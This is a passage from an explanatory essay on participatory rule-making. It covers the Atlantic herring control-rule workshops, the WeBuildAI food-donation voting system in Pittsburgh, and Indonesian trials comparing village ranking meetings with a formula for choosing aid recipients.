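The council let anyone come to the herring project's meetings, whereas organisers elsewhere had usually picked the participants. Feeney, Boelke and colleagues, who helped run the project, give three reasons in *Integrating management strategy evaluation into fisheries management* (2019): hundreds of people had an interest, people would have been suspicious of any selected group, and federal law required the council's meetings to be public. In Schreiber's report, *Amendment to Protect Herring as Forage Moves Forward*, Rich Ruais of the American Bluefin Tuna Association wanted managers to cast "the widest possible net" for input.

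The first workshop took place in Portland, Maine, in May 2016. Feeney and colleagues counted 64 participants. The New England Fishery Management Council's *Workshop on Atlantic Herring Acceptable Biological Catch Control Rule Management Strategy Evaluation* (2016) gives 69, including council staff. Herring and lobster fishers, anglers, whale-watching businesses, conservation groups and scientists attended. The lead facilitator came from outside New England, and the organisers asked managers to listen and let the public speak.

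Participants worked in small groups, and nobody asked them to rank or agree on their objectives. The main objectives the model could handle were as follows.

| Objective | Some of the measures proposed |
|---|---|
| Leave enough herring for predators | Share of years with a large spawning stock; weight or fat content of predators |
| Keep the herring fleet profitable | Average yearly catch; profit per tonne; years with no fishing |
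| Keep catches steady | Change in catch from one year to the next |
| Keep a normal mix of sizes and ages | Age structure of the herring; surviving tern chicks per nest |

They also asked for particular features in the rule. Some wanted boats to leave 30 per cent of the herring in the sea for birds and other predators, or to stop all fishing when the spawning stock fell to 40 per cent of its unfished size. Others wanted a rule that never closed the fishery, or one that kept the catch constant forever. The council approved the objectives, the measures and an initial range of rules by consensus. The analysts then reported on every measure the council had approved, including some they expected to be uninformative, so that the public could see all the results.

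Participants helped choose what the rule should aim for, but within limits that the modellers had set. The workshop listed high employment for a future evaluation, and listed a steady supply of lobster bait among the aims that managers would have to pursue by other means.

The model's most important omission was local depletion. Many people believed that large trawlers emptied a few square miles of herring within days, leaving tuna and whales nothing to eat there. The model treated the whole stock, from Maine to New Jersey, as one unit and set one catch limit for the year. The data and the predator models were too coarse to cover smaller areas or shorter periods. Several participants left partway through when they realised that the model would not cover local depletion.

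### How the simulated rules compared

The analysts tested 5,460 control rules. According to O'Keefe (2022), in *Development of harvest control rules for Atlantic herring*, they simulated each rule in eight scenarios, which covered every combination of three uncertain factors. These were whether herring were productive, whether they grew well, and whether scientists' estimates of the stock were biased. This gave about 43,700 combinations of rule and scenario. Other models then estimated how bluefin tuna, spiny dogfish and common terns would respond to each herring population.

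*The dream and the reality* (Deroba, Gaichas and colleagues, 2019) reports that catches were more stable under a constant limit, or under one that could change by no more than 15 per cent between settings. But fishers couldn't catch as much as under rules that let the limit follow the stock freely, and terns did worse. Setting the limit every year, every three years or every five years gave a similar range of results, so participants, who had asked for all three, no longer needed to argue about which to use.

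The choice of rule generally made little difference to the predators in the model. This must have surprised some participants, since many had arrived wanting a particular "forage" rule that scientists had recommended in 2012 for small fish that larger animals eat. O'Keefe's explanation is that the predators eat many other things, and that the condition of their prey may matter more than its abundance. The result is a fair reason to doubt that a stricter limit on the whole stock would help tuna much. It has little bearing on local depletion, because the model doesn't include bays and so can't show what happens when a trawler empties one.

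The council dealt with that complaint separately. It banned midwater trawls, large nets that boats tow above the seabed, within 12 nautical miles of most of the coast from Canada to Connecticut, and within 20 miles off eastern Cape Cod. The final rule (Federal Register, 2021) notes that there was little information on how trawling affected other users. The council had relied on maps of where the trawlers overlapped with them. Some in the herring industry called the ban an "illegitimate political compromise". The ban was the most bitter part of the dispute, more divisive than the control rule, and it was settled through the ordinary political process with little help from the model.

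### Self-selected participants and a deadline

Feeney and colleagues describe several problems with the open invitation. Some participants knew the science well, while others had never attended a fisheries meeting. Only about half of the 65 people at the next workshop, in December 2016, had been at the first, so the organisers spent time repeating earlier material. They suspected that interest groups had hired some of the people who came, and they warn that experienced or well-funded groups could "stack the deck". This was partly why they avoided requiring a consensus.

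Because the process was open, it also drew people the organisers would probably never have thought to invite. Federal seabird scientists brought data on how many tern chicks survive when herring are plentiful. The analysts had lacked this expertise, and terns were the predator that fared worse under the steady-catch rules.

Some misunderstandings could have distorted the objectives. When an analyst asked how often a closure would be acceptable, herring fishers said they could tolerate closures quite well. In New England, a closure usually means that boats have caught the year's limit and must stop fishing until the next year. The analyst meant a year with no herring fishing at all, and the fishers were alarmed when they found out. If nobody had noticed, the model might have represented nearly the opposite of their real preference.

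Several participants were reluctant to state their preferences publicly, and others exaggerated theirs. The organisers attributed this to people treating the workshop as a negotiation when it was meant to create a tool for comparing rules. But treating it as a negotiation was reasonable, because the council was going to use their answers to make policy and their opponents were in the room. Participants became more open once they saw that the analysts would look for rules that met their criteria.

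The December workshop was supposed to cut the thousands of rules to a manageable number, but it ran out of time. Management deadlines ruled out a third workshop, so the council narrowed the list itself, with advice from its technical and advisory bodies at public meetings, and approved ten rules in April 2017. Participants had influenced the objectives and the range of options, but as a group they never weighed one objective against another, which would have required tuna fishers and herring fishers to say how much each would give up.

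Only a few evaluation forms came back, 15 from the first workshop and 19 from the second, but they fit this account. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement that there had been enough opportunity to give input rose from 4.1 to 4.5, while agreement that the workshop had achieved its goals barely changed, from 3.3 to 3.2.

### The rule that the council adopted

In 2018, shortly before the final decision, a new stock assessment found that far fewer young herring were surviving than scientists had thought. That year's catch limit was 111,000 tonnes. O'Keefe gives the 2019 limits that four of the rules would have produced.

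| Control rule | Projected limit for 2019 |
|---|---|
| Existing rule | 17,700 tonnes |
| An early "strawman" rule with fixed settings | 0 |
| Option 4B, which did better on fishery measures | 14,500 tonnes |
| Option 4E, which did better on ecosystem measures | 2,000 tonnes |

Attention shifted from the ecosystem's long-term health to the next year's income. In September 2018 the council chose a revised version of option 4B that allowed more fishing than the original. O'Keefe notes that nobody had fully tested this version against the performance measures, and that it remains unclear how well it accounts for herring's role in the ecosystem. Feeney and colleagues call it a slight variation on a rule they had analysed and say it balances many objectives. Conservation groups were satisfied, and a joint letter published by Audubon supports it as a rule that protects forage.

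Feeney and colleagues say that some managers and members of the public clearly used the simulation results at the final meeting. This is reasonable evidence that the model influenced the choice, but weaker evidence that the participants did, because the council itself made the last and most consequential adjustment, under pressure from a stock assessment that no one at the workshops had seen.

The rule compares the spawning stock with a reference level, the stock size that would support the largest sustainable catch. At half the reference level or more, boats may fish at 80 per cent of the rate that would give that largest catch (the "full rate"). Below half, the permitted rate falls in a straight line and reaches zero at 10 per cent of the reference level. In between,

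permitted share of the full rate = 80% × (stock as % of reference level − 10) ÷ 40.

A simplified version of the rule gives these limits for an invented stock with a reference level of 100,000 tonnes and a full rate that removes 30 per cent of the fish each year.

| Spawning stock | Permitted share of full rate | Fish taken | Catch limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 tonnes | 80% | 24% | 14,400 tonnes |
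| 30,000 tonnes | 40% | 12% | 3,600 tonnes |
| 20,000 tonnes | 20% | 6% | 1,200 tonnes |
| 10,000 tonnes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the stock halves from 60,000 to 30,000 tonnes, the catch limit falls by three quarters, because the share of the stock that boats may catch also halves. Herring crews bear that loss when fish are already scarce, and most herring industry members who commented opposed the council's package. All the state and town governments and environmental groups that commented supported it.

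The rule that people had spent years arguing about also has a weakness, because scientists can change the rate it permits by revising the reference level. For the real herring stock, scientists put the 2019 spawning stock at 77,883 tonnes and the reference level at 269,000. The stock was therefore at 29 per cent of the reference level, and the formula permits 38 per cent of the full rate. In 2022 scientists changed their assumption about how many young fish to expect and lowered the reference level to about 185,000 tonnes. The same stock would be at 42 per cent of that level, and the formula would permit 64 per cent of the full rate, an increase of more than two thirds with no change to the rule. (The 2022 assessment changed other estimates too, so nobody actually set this limit.)

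Something similar happened in the repair-queue example, when the office changed how it scored waiting time but left the tenants' weights unchanged. Feeney and colleagues acknowledge that the council adopted the control rule without also specifying the method for estimating the stock. They think it is better practice to evaluate the two together, as the International Whaling Commission did with its revised procedure. The scientists probably had good reasons for lowering the reference level, but people who negotiate a formula also need some say, or at least some warning, when someone redefines its inputs.

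The herring have not recovered as hoped. NOAA Fisheries (2021), the federal fisheries agency, cut catch limits by 40 per cent for 2021 after an assessment found the stock overfished. O'Keefe reports that it was still overfished in 2022. The New England Fishery Management Council's *Atlantic Herring Plan Development Team Meeting* (2025) lists rebuilding the stock and addressing conflicts between users among the work still to do. ASMFC's *Atlantic Herring Management Board* (2026), an agenda from the commission of Atlantic states that share responsibility for herring, includes new assessments for managers to consider that August. Little of this is evidence against the workshops, because the shortage of young fish began before the first one.

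### When may managers set the rule aside?

A control rule may work poorly in conditions that its designers didn't simulate. Many fisheries therefore add provisions for "exceptional circumstances", which state in advance when managers may depart from the rule. Typical grounds are a survey result far outside the simulated range, missing data, or new evidence that the model misrepresented the fish's biology. Without such a provision, managers may have to follow a rule that no longer suits conditions in the fishery, but a vaguely worded one lets them abandon the rule whenever a limit is unpopular.

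The international commission that manages southern bluefin tuna chose a control rule in 2005 after extensive simulation, but never put it into effect. In 2006, reviews found evidence of large unreported catches over many years, which meant the catch history used in the simulations was wrong. The commission adopted a new rule in 2011, along with a process for deciding each year whether exceptional circumstances exist that could justify setting the rule aside. The commission's scientists advise on that question, and its member governments decide what to do.

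The herring regulation has a short provision of this kind. The Federal Register lists three situations in which the council can revise the control rule through a framework adjustment, a quicker procedure than a full amendment:

- Scientists can't provide a quantitative stock assessment.
- The formula produces catch limits that the available information doesn't justify.
- The stock needs a rebuilding programme.

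In October 2020, before the final rule appeared in January 2021, NOAA Fisheries told the council that herring were overfished and asked for a rebuilding plan. The council could revise the formula but did not have to. The agency described the limits for 2021 to 2023 as consistent with the same harvest policy, and a 2024 notice in the Federal Register still gives the original formula.

The agency also has a broader power to change catch limits during the fishing year, after consulting the council, to meet conservation and management objectives. It used this power in August 2018, before the new control rule existed, to cut that year's limit by about half. Some people wanted still more discretion. Fishermen's Voice's *Severe Cuts Projected for Herring Fishery* reports that supporters of the old rule wanted the council to keep its flexibility, particularly with cuts coming. Feeney and colleagues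 met managers and fishers who feared that a fixed formula meant "taking the management out of managing".

A whale-watching company that sees no herring all summer can't invoke any of these provisions, and neither can a herring crew that thinks the survey has missed the fish. They can speak at a council meeting, comment on a proposal or go to court, but the council and the agency decide whether the circumstances are exceptional. The agency can approve, reject or partly approve the council's proposals, but it can't rewrite them.

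An AI system could have a similar provision, and the people it governs could share the power to invoke it. In the repair-queue example, the housing office and the tenants' association might agree that either side can suspend the formula if more than a tenth of urgent repairs take over a month, or if the office changes how it scores defects without telling anyone. The office would then send the crew to the most dangerous defects first until both sides agreed on a replacement. The tenants would need the repair records to prove their case. They would also need to settle the interim arrangement in advance, because otherwise the office could respond to every suspension by saying that it had nothing else to use.

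## How can people's judgments be turned into an objective that a machine follows?

Participants at the herring workshops said what they wanted from a control rule, but they never had to decide how much of one aim to give up for another. WeBuildAI is a method for putting such trade-offs into software. It builds a small computer model of each participant's judgments and uses the models' votes to make every decision. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (*WeBuildAI*, 2019) tested the method over a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food from donors such as shops and caterers.

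Volunteers drive the food to pantries, shelters and other recipient organisations. Dispatchers on the charity's staff choose which organisation gets each donation, and one dispatcher might handle more than 100 donations on a busy day. Food often went to places that the dispatcher happened to remember or that answered the phone, and a fifth of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted to send more food where need was greater, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so this could mean longer drives for volunteers.

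### Choosing the factors

The researchers took their list of factors from an earlier study. Lee, Kim and Lizarondo (2017), in *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, had asked 31 people what a fair allocation would look like, including donors, volunteers, staff of recipient organisations and clients of a food pantry. The WeBuildAI team kept the factors that people mentioned most and for which it could find reliable data:

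- travel time from donor to recipient
- number of clients the organisation serves
- access to fresh food in the clients' neighbourhood
- median income there
- poverty rate there
- weeks since the organisation's last donation
- donations it received in the past three months
- whether the food is a common type, such as bread, or an uncommon one, such as meat

The team left out addresses and types of organisation, because these might hint at clients' race, age or gender and bring out prejudice.

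Because each factor needed reliable data, the list omits some concerns people raised and includes some doubtful measures. People had said it mattered how quickly an organisation could hand out food, but the list has no such factor. It does include neighbourhood income, presumably because the census publishes it, even though someone from a recipient organisation had warned that this misrepresents people whom gentrification has forced to move. Later voting could not correct either choice, since the models can only weigh the factors they have.

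### Fitting a model to one person

There were 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one: the three staff members who oversaw matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Each spent an hour with a researcher, answering 40 to 50 questions about which of two randomly generated recipients should get a donation. A participant might choose between a small pantry 10 minutes away that received food last week and a larger one 40 minutes away, in a poorer area, that had received nothing for two months. Thirteen participants later answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their models.

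The software then looked for weights that would explain a person's answers. It multiplied each factor by a weight and added the results to give every recipient a score. People don't always answer consistently, so the method assumes that a person sees each score with some random error, drawn from a bell curve. In the version that Procaccia (2026), in *Social Choice and AI*, teaches, the errors have a size that gives a simple formula:

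chance of choosing A over B = Φ(score of A − score of B),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

Suppose a volunteer's model gives poverty a weight of 3 and travel time a weight of −2, with both factors on a scale from 0 to 1. A distant shelter in a poor area rates 0.8 for poverty and 0.7 for travel time, so it scores 2.4 − 1.4 = 1.0. A nearby pantry rates 0.3 for poverty and 0.2 for travel time, so it scores 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The difference is 0.5, so the model predicts that the volunteer will choose the shelter about 69 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the weights to make the volunteer's actual answers as probable as possible.

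Fifteen participants also wrote explicit rules, assigning points to each factor by hand and testing the result on a few pairs. They then answered 50 new comparisons and saw how well each model predicted their answers. For the 14 participants whose accuracy Lee and colleagues report, the trained models were right 83 per cent of the time on average (range 56 to 94) and the handwritten rules 78 per cent (range 68 to 92). Random guessing would average 50 per cent. Ten participants chose the trained model to represent them and five chose their own rules, without being told which was which.

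A man who ran a shelter and food pantry chose his handwritten rule over the trained model, although the rule matched only 76 per cent of his answers and the model matched 90. He thought policy should follow principles, and he trusted the rule more than his own case-by-case answers. One of the charity's staff chose the trained model because she thought it was closer to what mattered in practice. Her written rule favoured poor areas, but her paired choices put more weight on travel time, because the questions made her think about the day's deliveries. So the same person can end up with two different objectives depending on how the question is asked, and it isn't obvious which one reflects what they really want.

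### Counting the votes

When a donation comes in, each person's model ranks all the eligible recipients. The system combines the rankings with the Borda rule, a voting method that assigns points by position. With three recipients, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none.

| Voter | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's dispatcher | Pantry | Club | Shelter |
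| Recipient organisation's worker | Shelter | Club | Pantry |
| Volunteer | Shelter | Pantry | Club |

The food goes to the shelter if every vote counts once, but to the pantry if the dispatcher's vote counts twice, even though nobody has changed their mind.

| Weights (dispatcher, recipient, volunteer) | Pantry | Club | Shelter | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | Shelter |
| 2, 1, 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | Pantry |
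| 46, 24, 19 | 111 | 70 | 86 | Pantry |

The bottom row uses the real weights from Pittsburgh, leaving out the donors' 11 per cent. The researchers set these weights by asking participants how much each group's vote should count and averaging the answers. All but one wanted unequal weights, and 13 of 15 gave the charity's staff the most weight because the staff knew the whole operation. Even most donors gave their own group the least weight.

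The system divided each group's votes equally among its members, so the weights were more unequal per person than per group. Three staff members shared 46 votes, or about 15 each, while eight people from recipient organisations shared 24, or three each. A staff member's judgment therefore counted about five times as much as that of someone from a recipient organisation. The participants agreed to the group weights, which makes them more legitimate than weights set by the charity alone. But nobody outside the process had a say in them, and the researchers defined the groups.

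### From votes to a dispatcher's screen

The dispatcher would see the top 12 recipients and could choose any of them. Each was listed with its Borda score, the average rank that each group gave it, and any factors on which it stood out, such as a very high poverty rate. Nearly all the participants liked having a person make the final decision, since a dispatcher might have information that the software lacked. But in the terms used for the repair queue, this makes the vote advice, and donors, volunteers and recipients could not veto any delivery.

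When the staff compared the models, they also found that some staff members favoured mid-sized organisations and others favoured large ones, although no policy called for the difference. They had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but several volunteers' models gave as much weight to need. One staff member wondered whether she had been listening mainly to the people who complained.

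All the participants said the process made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer. But one volunteer trusted the charity less afterwards, because its staff gave little weight to the poverty and food-access measures that mattered most to her. As with the fisheries studies, we can learn from these reports how people felt about taking part, but little about who got the food.

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from 169 donors between March and August 2018. The Gini index in the table measures inequality, from 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations to 100 if one organisation gets them all.

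| Measure | Human dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the least-served half of organisations | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance per delivery | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The charity had feared that fairer distribution would mean longer trips, but in the simulation it did not. However, every simulated delivery succeeded. The researchers screened out organisations that were closed or didn't take the type of food, but they couldn't know whether a pantry would have accepted a particular load or whether a volunteer would have signed up to drive it. Some of the inequality in the record of human allocations may come from organisations that declined donations.

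The test also can't show that participation caused the improvement. Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, more equal than the algorithm's 42, although random choice does nothing to favour poorer areas. Any formula that gives weight to the time since an organisation last received food would spread donations out. The study doesn't compare the algorithm with a sensible formula that engineers wrote without community input. The same gap exists across the field. In *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*, a workshop proposal that Lee co-wrote, Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025) find "limited evidence" that participatory design leads to responsible AI.

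### What the charity put into use

By 2019 the researchers had built the tool into the charity's management software and planned to deploy it. There is no sign that the voting system was ever put into use. Procaccia, who helped develop it, was still teaching the case with the results from the 2018 records in spring 2026.

In 2024, Food Rescue Hero, the platform that 412 Food Rescue and similar charities use, put a simpler tool called Suggested Nonprofits into service. *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* (Food Rescue Hero, 2024) traces it to research with Lee and a colleague. The software removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then moves the others up the list if they are close to the donor or haven't received anything for a while. It doesn't use data on food insecurity because that data is patchy across the platform's service areas. The platform's description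 doesn't mention votes, personal models or group weights.

So the research probably influenced which factors the tool considers, but the tool doesn't seem to let the people involved weigh those factors, which was the distinctive part of the research. It also leaves out poverty and food access, the factors that the dissatisfied volunteer had cared about. There may have been good practical reasons for this, since the platform served almost 3,000 organisations in 2023 and building 23 personal models in each city would have taken a lot of work.

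Ridge, writing for the platform in *People Over Algorithms*, reports that organisations in the lowest quarter for deliveries have doubled their deliveries since the launch. This is encouraging, but there is no comparison group. Organisations selected because they had a bad period tend to improve anyway, and the total amount of food may also have grown.

The platform's team can change the ranking, and it has refined the tool after asking dispatchers for feedback. Each charity can decide whether to include organisations with missing data, and a dispatcher can ignore any suggestion. The published descriptions mention no such powers for recipient organisations, volunteers or donors. Lee and colleagues had hoped to run an open system in which people could join at any time and update their models. Without something like that, people who take part in the design influence it only once, and the operator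 can later replace the result without asking anyone.

### Did the people who ate the food take part?

They did not help build the algorithm. The 23 models included one from an animal shelter employee but none from a food pantry client.

Lee and colleagues give several reasons why staff of the recipient organisations spoke for the pantries' clients. Clients usually don't know where a pantry's food comes from, so they had no experience of the delivery process to draw on. The charity had no contact details for them, for privacy reasons, and some lack regular access to email or a phone.

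The practical obstacles were real, but the argument from experience is weak. People can judge whether poverty should count for more than distance without knowing how volunteers sign up for trips. Clients had already made such judgments in 2017, when Lee, Kim and Lizarondo interviewed five of them for about 15 minutes each as they queued at a pantry. All five thought that greater need should increase the chance of getting food, and one suggested that people vote on which factors should define need. Staff at recipient organisations were less sure. Three declined to rank the factors, and one said they could not tell whose hunger mattered more.

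The change in participants also changed the mix of race and income. Four of the five clients were African American. In the later study, one participant was Asian and the rest were white, and those who answered a survey had an average household income of $65,700. A pantry director may represent her clients well, but she also has an organisation to run, and might reasonably prefer regular deliveries that suit her staff even if irregular ones would suit her clients better.

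Better recruitment would help only partly. WeBuildAI asked 23 participants to attend four or five sessions over a year, at $10 an hour, and eight dropped out. Garg (2025) argues in *Heterogeneous participation and allocation skews* that when systems ask people for their preferences, they tend to get more input from those who are already better off, who can more easily spare the time. He asks whether offering people a choice is always worthwhile. For food aid, a short questionnaire at the pantry might represent clients better than a thorough process that few could finish.

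### Objections to a single collective objective

Suppose recruitment worked perfectly. There would still be technical problems with turning many people's judgments into one objective.

People's answers are unstable. One volunteer sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, until writing a rule made her decide that size shouldn't matter. Lee and colleagues reply that the process helps people form a view, because they answer, see what their answers imply, and correct the model. They also noticed that a model tended to predict badly when its owner admitted to applying rules inconsistently, so low accuracy can be a sign of inconsistency. This seems right, but it works less well for the staff member who favoured need on paper and short trips in practice, because she was consistent within each exercise but her answers conflicted between the two.

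The model can also misrepresent a stable view. Several participants preferred medium-sized organisations, but a model with a single weight for size can only favour bigger or smaller ones. The researchers tried a version that could favour the middle. It matched the form of people's preferences better, but its predictions were slightly worse because it had to learn more weights from the same answers. The researchers kept the simpler model.

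Prediction errors were the main reason for choosing Borda. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) asked which voting rules would usually give the same result with predicted rankings as with people's true ones. They proved that if two recipients' true Borda scores are far enough apart, the chance that errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. A large family of rules based on head-to-head majorities lacks this guarantee. If 12 of 23 people prefer A to B, one wrong prediction can reverse the majority. Borda adds up positions across the whole list, so random errors tend to cancel. But the proof assumes that errors for different people are independent. If every model misses the preference for medium-sized organisations in the same way, the errors add up.

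Borda also has a flaw, which is that removing a losing option can change the result. In the invented vote, with the dispatcher's vote counting twice, the pantry beats the shelter by 5 points to 4. If the club is closed that day and the models rank only the other two, the pantry and the shelter tie with two votes each. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no way of combining rankings can always avoid this problem and also respect unanimous preferences, unless one voter dictates the result. Kahng and colleagues accept that no rule is perfect and argue that the choice of rule should depend on its use, which in their case calls for robustness to errors. That is reasonable, but whoever decides which organisations are on the list still has some influence over which of them wins.

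People might answer strategically. A large pantry, for example, could pretend to think that large organisations should be favoured. Lee and colleagues consider it "virtually impossible" to profit from this, because one model takes part in many unpredictable decisions and affects each only indirectly. Their argument is convincing for a single delivery but less so over a year, since a model that always favours large organisations would tilt every vote slightly towards the large pantry. With three votes in 100 the tilt would be small, and in the 2017 interviews two organisations near big grocery shops said they would accept a fairer system even if they lost by it. The incentive would be stronger if the system allocated housing or cash, and the researchers agree that the risk of strategic answers needs testing in practice.

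Averaging can also leave a minority with no influence. Suppose 100 voters decide where to send each of 50 donations, and 80 always choose the nearer of two places while 20 always choose the poorer. The nearer place gets all 50 donations, because the system holds a new vote each time. A rule that shared out the decisions in proportion would give the poorer place 10. Something milder happened in Pittsburgh, where the top 12 often left out every group's first choice. Seven participants asked to see those first choices as well. That would be easy to add and would let a dispatcher notice when recipient organisations kept losing, but she would still have to decide to do something about it.

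Some people reject all the options they are given. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020), whose title describes this problem, discusses *WeBuildAI* as one of several attempts to build algorithms out of individual preferences. Three of the five volunteers in the 2017 interviews thought every organisation should have an equal chance, but a person who believes in drawing lots still has to pick a winner in each paired comparison. A member of the public suggested that recipient organisations talk to each other and decide who needed the food most. No set of weights can express that proposal, because it would replace the formula with a conversation, as village meetings do when they rank households for aid.

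### Newer ways to combine or separate views

Procaccia's 2026 lecture sketches a method called generative social choice, for cases where nobody has listed the options in advance. Participants first answer a survey. A language model then estimates how satisfied a given participant would be with a given statement, and writes new statements for chosen groups of participants. For a group of 30, the organisers might ask for the statement that makes the 20th most satisfied member as satisfied as possible, so that it has to appeal to 20 people and not just a few enthusiasts. Organisers could repeat this for different groups and get several statements, which would show differences between the groups that an average would hide.

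This method would have let the people who wanted a lottery say so. But its mathematical guarantees assume that the language model does both jobs perfectly, and the lecture gives no trial results. The method also produces statements, so someone would again have to choose weights to turn "poorer areas should come first, within reason" into a ranking of pantries.

412 Food Rescue's newest AI tool learns from one group, its volunteers. *RescueLens* (Raman, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool uses a language model to sort the comments they leave after each trip, such as reports that a pantry was closed or that a shop had nothing to give. It then ranks donors and recipients by the share of their trips that went badly, so staff know whom to contact first. Half a per cent of donors accounted for more than 30 per cent of the problems. The charity has used the tool since May 2025. In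 tests, it found 96 per cent of the problems volunteers reported, and 71 per cent of the problems it flagged were real.

The researchers designed the tool after interviewing three of the charity's organisers, and it seems to save the organisers time. Its objective is to reduce trouble for volunteers. A pantry moves up the list when drivers complain about it, but the ranking does not account for a pantry's complaints about late drivers or spoiled food.

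## What changed when villages chose aid recipients instead of a formula?

Unlike the clients of Pittsburgh's food pantries, some villagers in Indonesia got to decide whose need should come first. Trials there randomly assigned some villages to choose aid recipients themselves and others to use a government formula. These trials are the strongest experimental evidence on what happens when a community's own objective replaces one that officials built into a statistical model.

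The formula is a proxy means test. Rich countries can check a claimant's income against official records, but most poor people in Indonesia work informally and have no record of their earnings, so the government predicts each household's consumption from things an official can see. Statisticians use regression on an earlier survey, which measured some households' consumption in detail, to estimate how consumption per person varies with housing, possessions and family make-up. Officials then visit households, record the same features and calculate each household's predicted consumption per person. The households with the lowest predictions get the aid.

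Suppose a formula starts at 250,000 rupiah a month per person, adds 60,000 for brick walls and 90,000 for a motorcycle, and subtracts 20,000 for each child. A family with brick walls, a motorcycle and three children scores 340,000. If the main earner fell ill last month and the family now lives on 200,000 per person, its score is still 340,000, because it still has the walls and the motorcycle.

Indonesia used a test of this kind, together with lists from neighbourhood leaders, for a large cash programme that began in 2005. The World Bank estimated that 45 per cent of the money went to households that weren't poor, and that 47 per cent of poor households got nothing. People protested about the lists, and more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part.

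### Ranking neighbours on a string

In *Targeting the Poor*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012) worked with the government in one neighbourhood of about 54 households in each of 640 villages. Each selected household would receive a single payment of about $3, a little more than a day's wage. The government fixed the number of places in advance, enough for about 30 per cent of households.

In 209 villages, the formula determined who received aid. It used 49 features, weighted differently in each district, and on average explained 48 per cent of the variation in consumption.

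In another 214 villages, residents decided at a meeting, which 45 per cent of households attended on average. A facilitator spent 15 minutes asking how poor households differed from better-off ones. He then hung up a string running from poorest to best off and took two name cards from a shuffled pile. The group said which household was better off, and he hung both cards on the string. He placed each new card by comparing it with those already there, then read out the full ranking so that people could correct it. Residents knew that the lowest-ranked households would get the money, but not how many households that would be. The facilitator told them that the government would not interfere with their ranking.

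The remaining 217 villages used a hybrid method. They held the same kind of meeting, but officials then applied the formula to the lowest-ranked households, checking three households for every two places. Residents knew about this check beforehand.

The researchers had already surveyed a sample of households about their consumption. They used a poverty line of about $2 per person a day, adjusted for local prices, and counted an error when a household below the line did not get the money or one above it did.

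| Error | Formula | Village meeting | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result, all households | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Above the line but got money | 18% | 23% | 22% |
| Below the line but missed out | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Among the poorest half of the poor, missed out | 48% | 47% | 47% |

Only the differences in the second row are significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Most of the meetings' extra errors involved households near the line, so those errors would have had little effect on poverty. In a simulation with monthly payments of 100,000 rupiah, the poverty rate fell from 33.9 per cent to 31.5 under the formula and 32.0 under the meetings. The difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

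Fixing the number of places in each village hid one of the formula's advantages, its ability to compare households across villages. Villagers at a meeting can rank 54 neighbours, but they can't tell whether their village is poorer than the next one. Alatas and colleagues calculate that if the formula had also been used to divide places between villages, it would have beaten the community methods by six percentage points instead of three.

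Residents much preferred the meetings. Complaint boxes received an average of 1.7 complaints in formula villages and 0.6 in meeting villages. Among neighbourhood heads, 94 per cent considered the meeting an appropriate method, compared with 57 per cent for the formula. Satisfaction was just as high in villages where the head had invited only a few local leaders, so it didn't depend on attending. Residents may have liked the resulting list, or liked knowing that local people had drawn it up.

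The hybrid, in which villagers ranked their neighbours and a formula then made the final choice, was a failure. It made about as many errors as the meetings, cost the most to run ($166 a village, compared with $146 for the formula and $65 for the meetings), and left households about as satisfied as the formula did. Giving the formula the final choice seems to lose most of the goodwill that a meeting creates.

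### Did villagers misjudge poverty or define it differently?

Before the experiment, the researchers asked households to rank some of their neighbours in private, and to place themselves on a six-step ladder from poorest to richest. They could then measure how closely each method's ranking agreed with these views. A correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

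| Compared with | Formula | Village meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Measured consumption | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Neighbourhood head's private ranking | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Households' ratings of themselves | 0.34 | 0.45 |

So the meetings followed consumption less closely than the formula did, but they matched villagers' views of each other much better and their views of themselves somewhat better.

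Villagers' private rankings helped to predict a household's consumption even after the researchers accounted for its formula score, so villagers knew things about their neighbours that the formula left out. The meetings were at least as accurate as the formula for the first few households they ranked, but became less accurate as they went on. A household whose card came up last was about five percentage points more likely to get the money than one whose card came up first. Because the order was random, this part of the difference from the formula was error, probably from tiredness.

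Other differences look deliberate. Among households with the same consumption per person, villagers ranked widows' households about 11 percentiles poorer. They ranked large families as better off, presumably because people who share a house can live more cheaply. They also ranked relatives of local leaders as better off, perhaps because those relatives could expect help in a bad month. Separate tests found no sign that leaders had steered money to their families. Households that spent more on tobacco and alcohol were ranked as poorer, so villagers don't seem to have punished them for that spending.

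These views were widely shared. Daytime meetings brought in more women, and limiting meetings to a few leaders changed who took part even more, but neither changed the ranking much.

### Editing the formula's list

People had little reason to fight over the pilot's $3 payment, so the government wanted to know whether the results would hold when more was at stake. It was expanding a cash programme for very poor families with children or a pregnant woman, worth almost $1,000 to a typical family over six years. *Targeting the poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2014) reports the resulting trial in 600 villages. *Community Targeting at Scale* (Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues) later compared that trial with the pilot and with a national programme.

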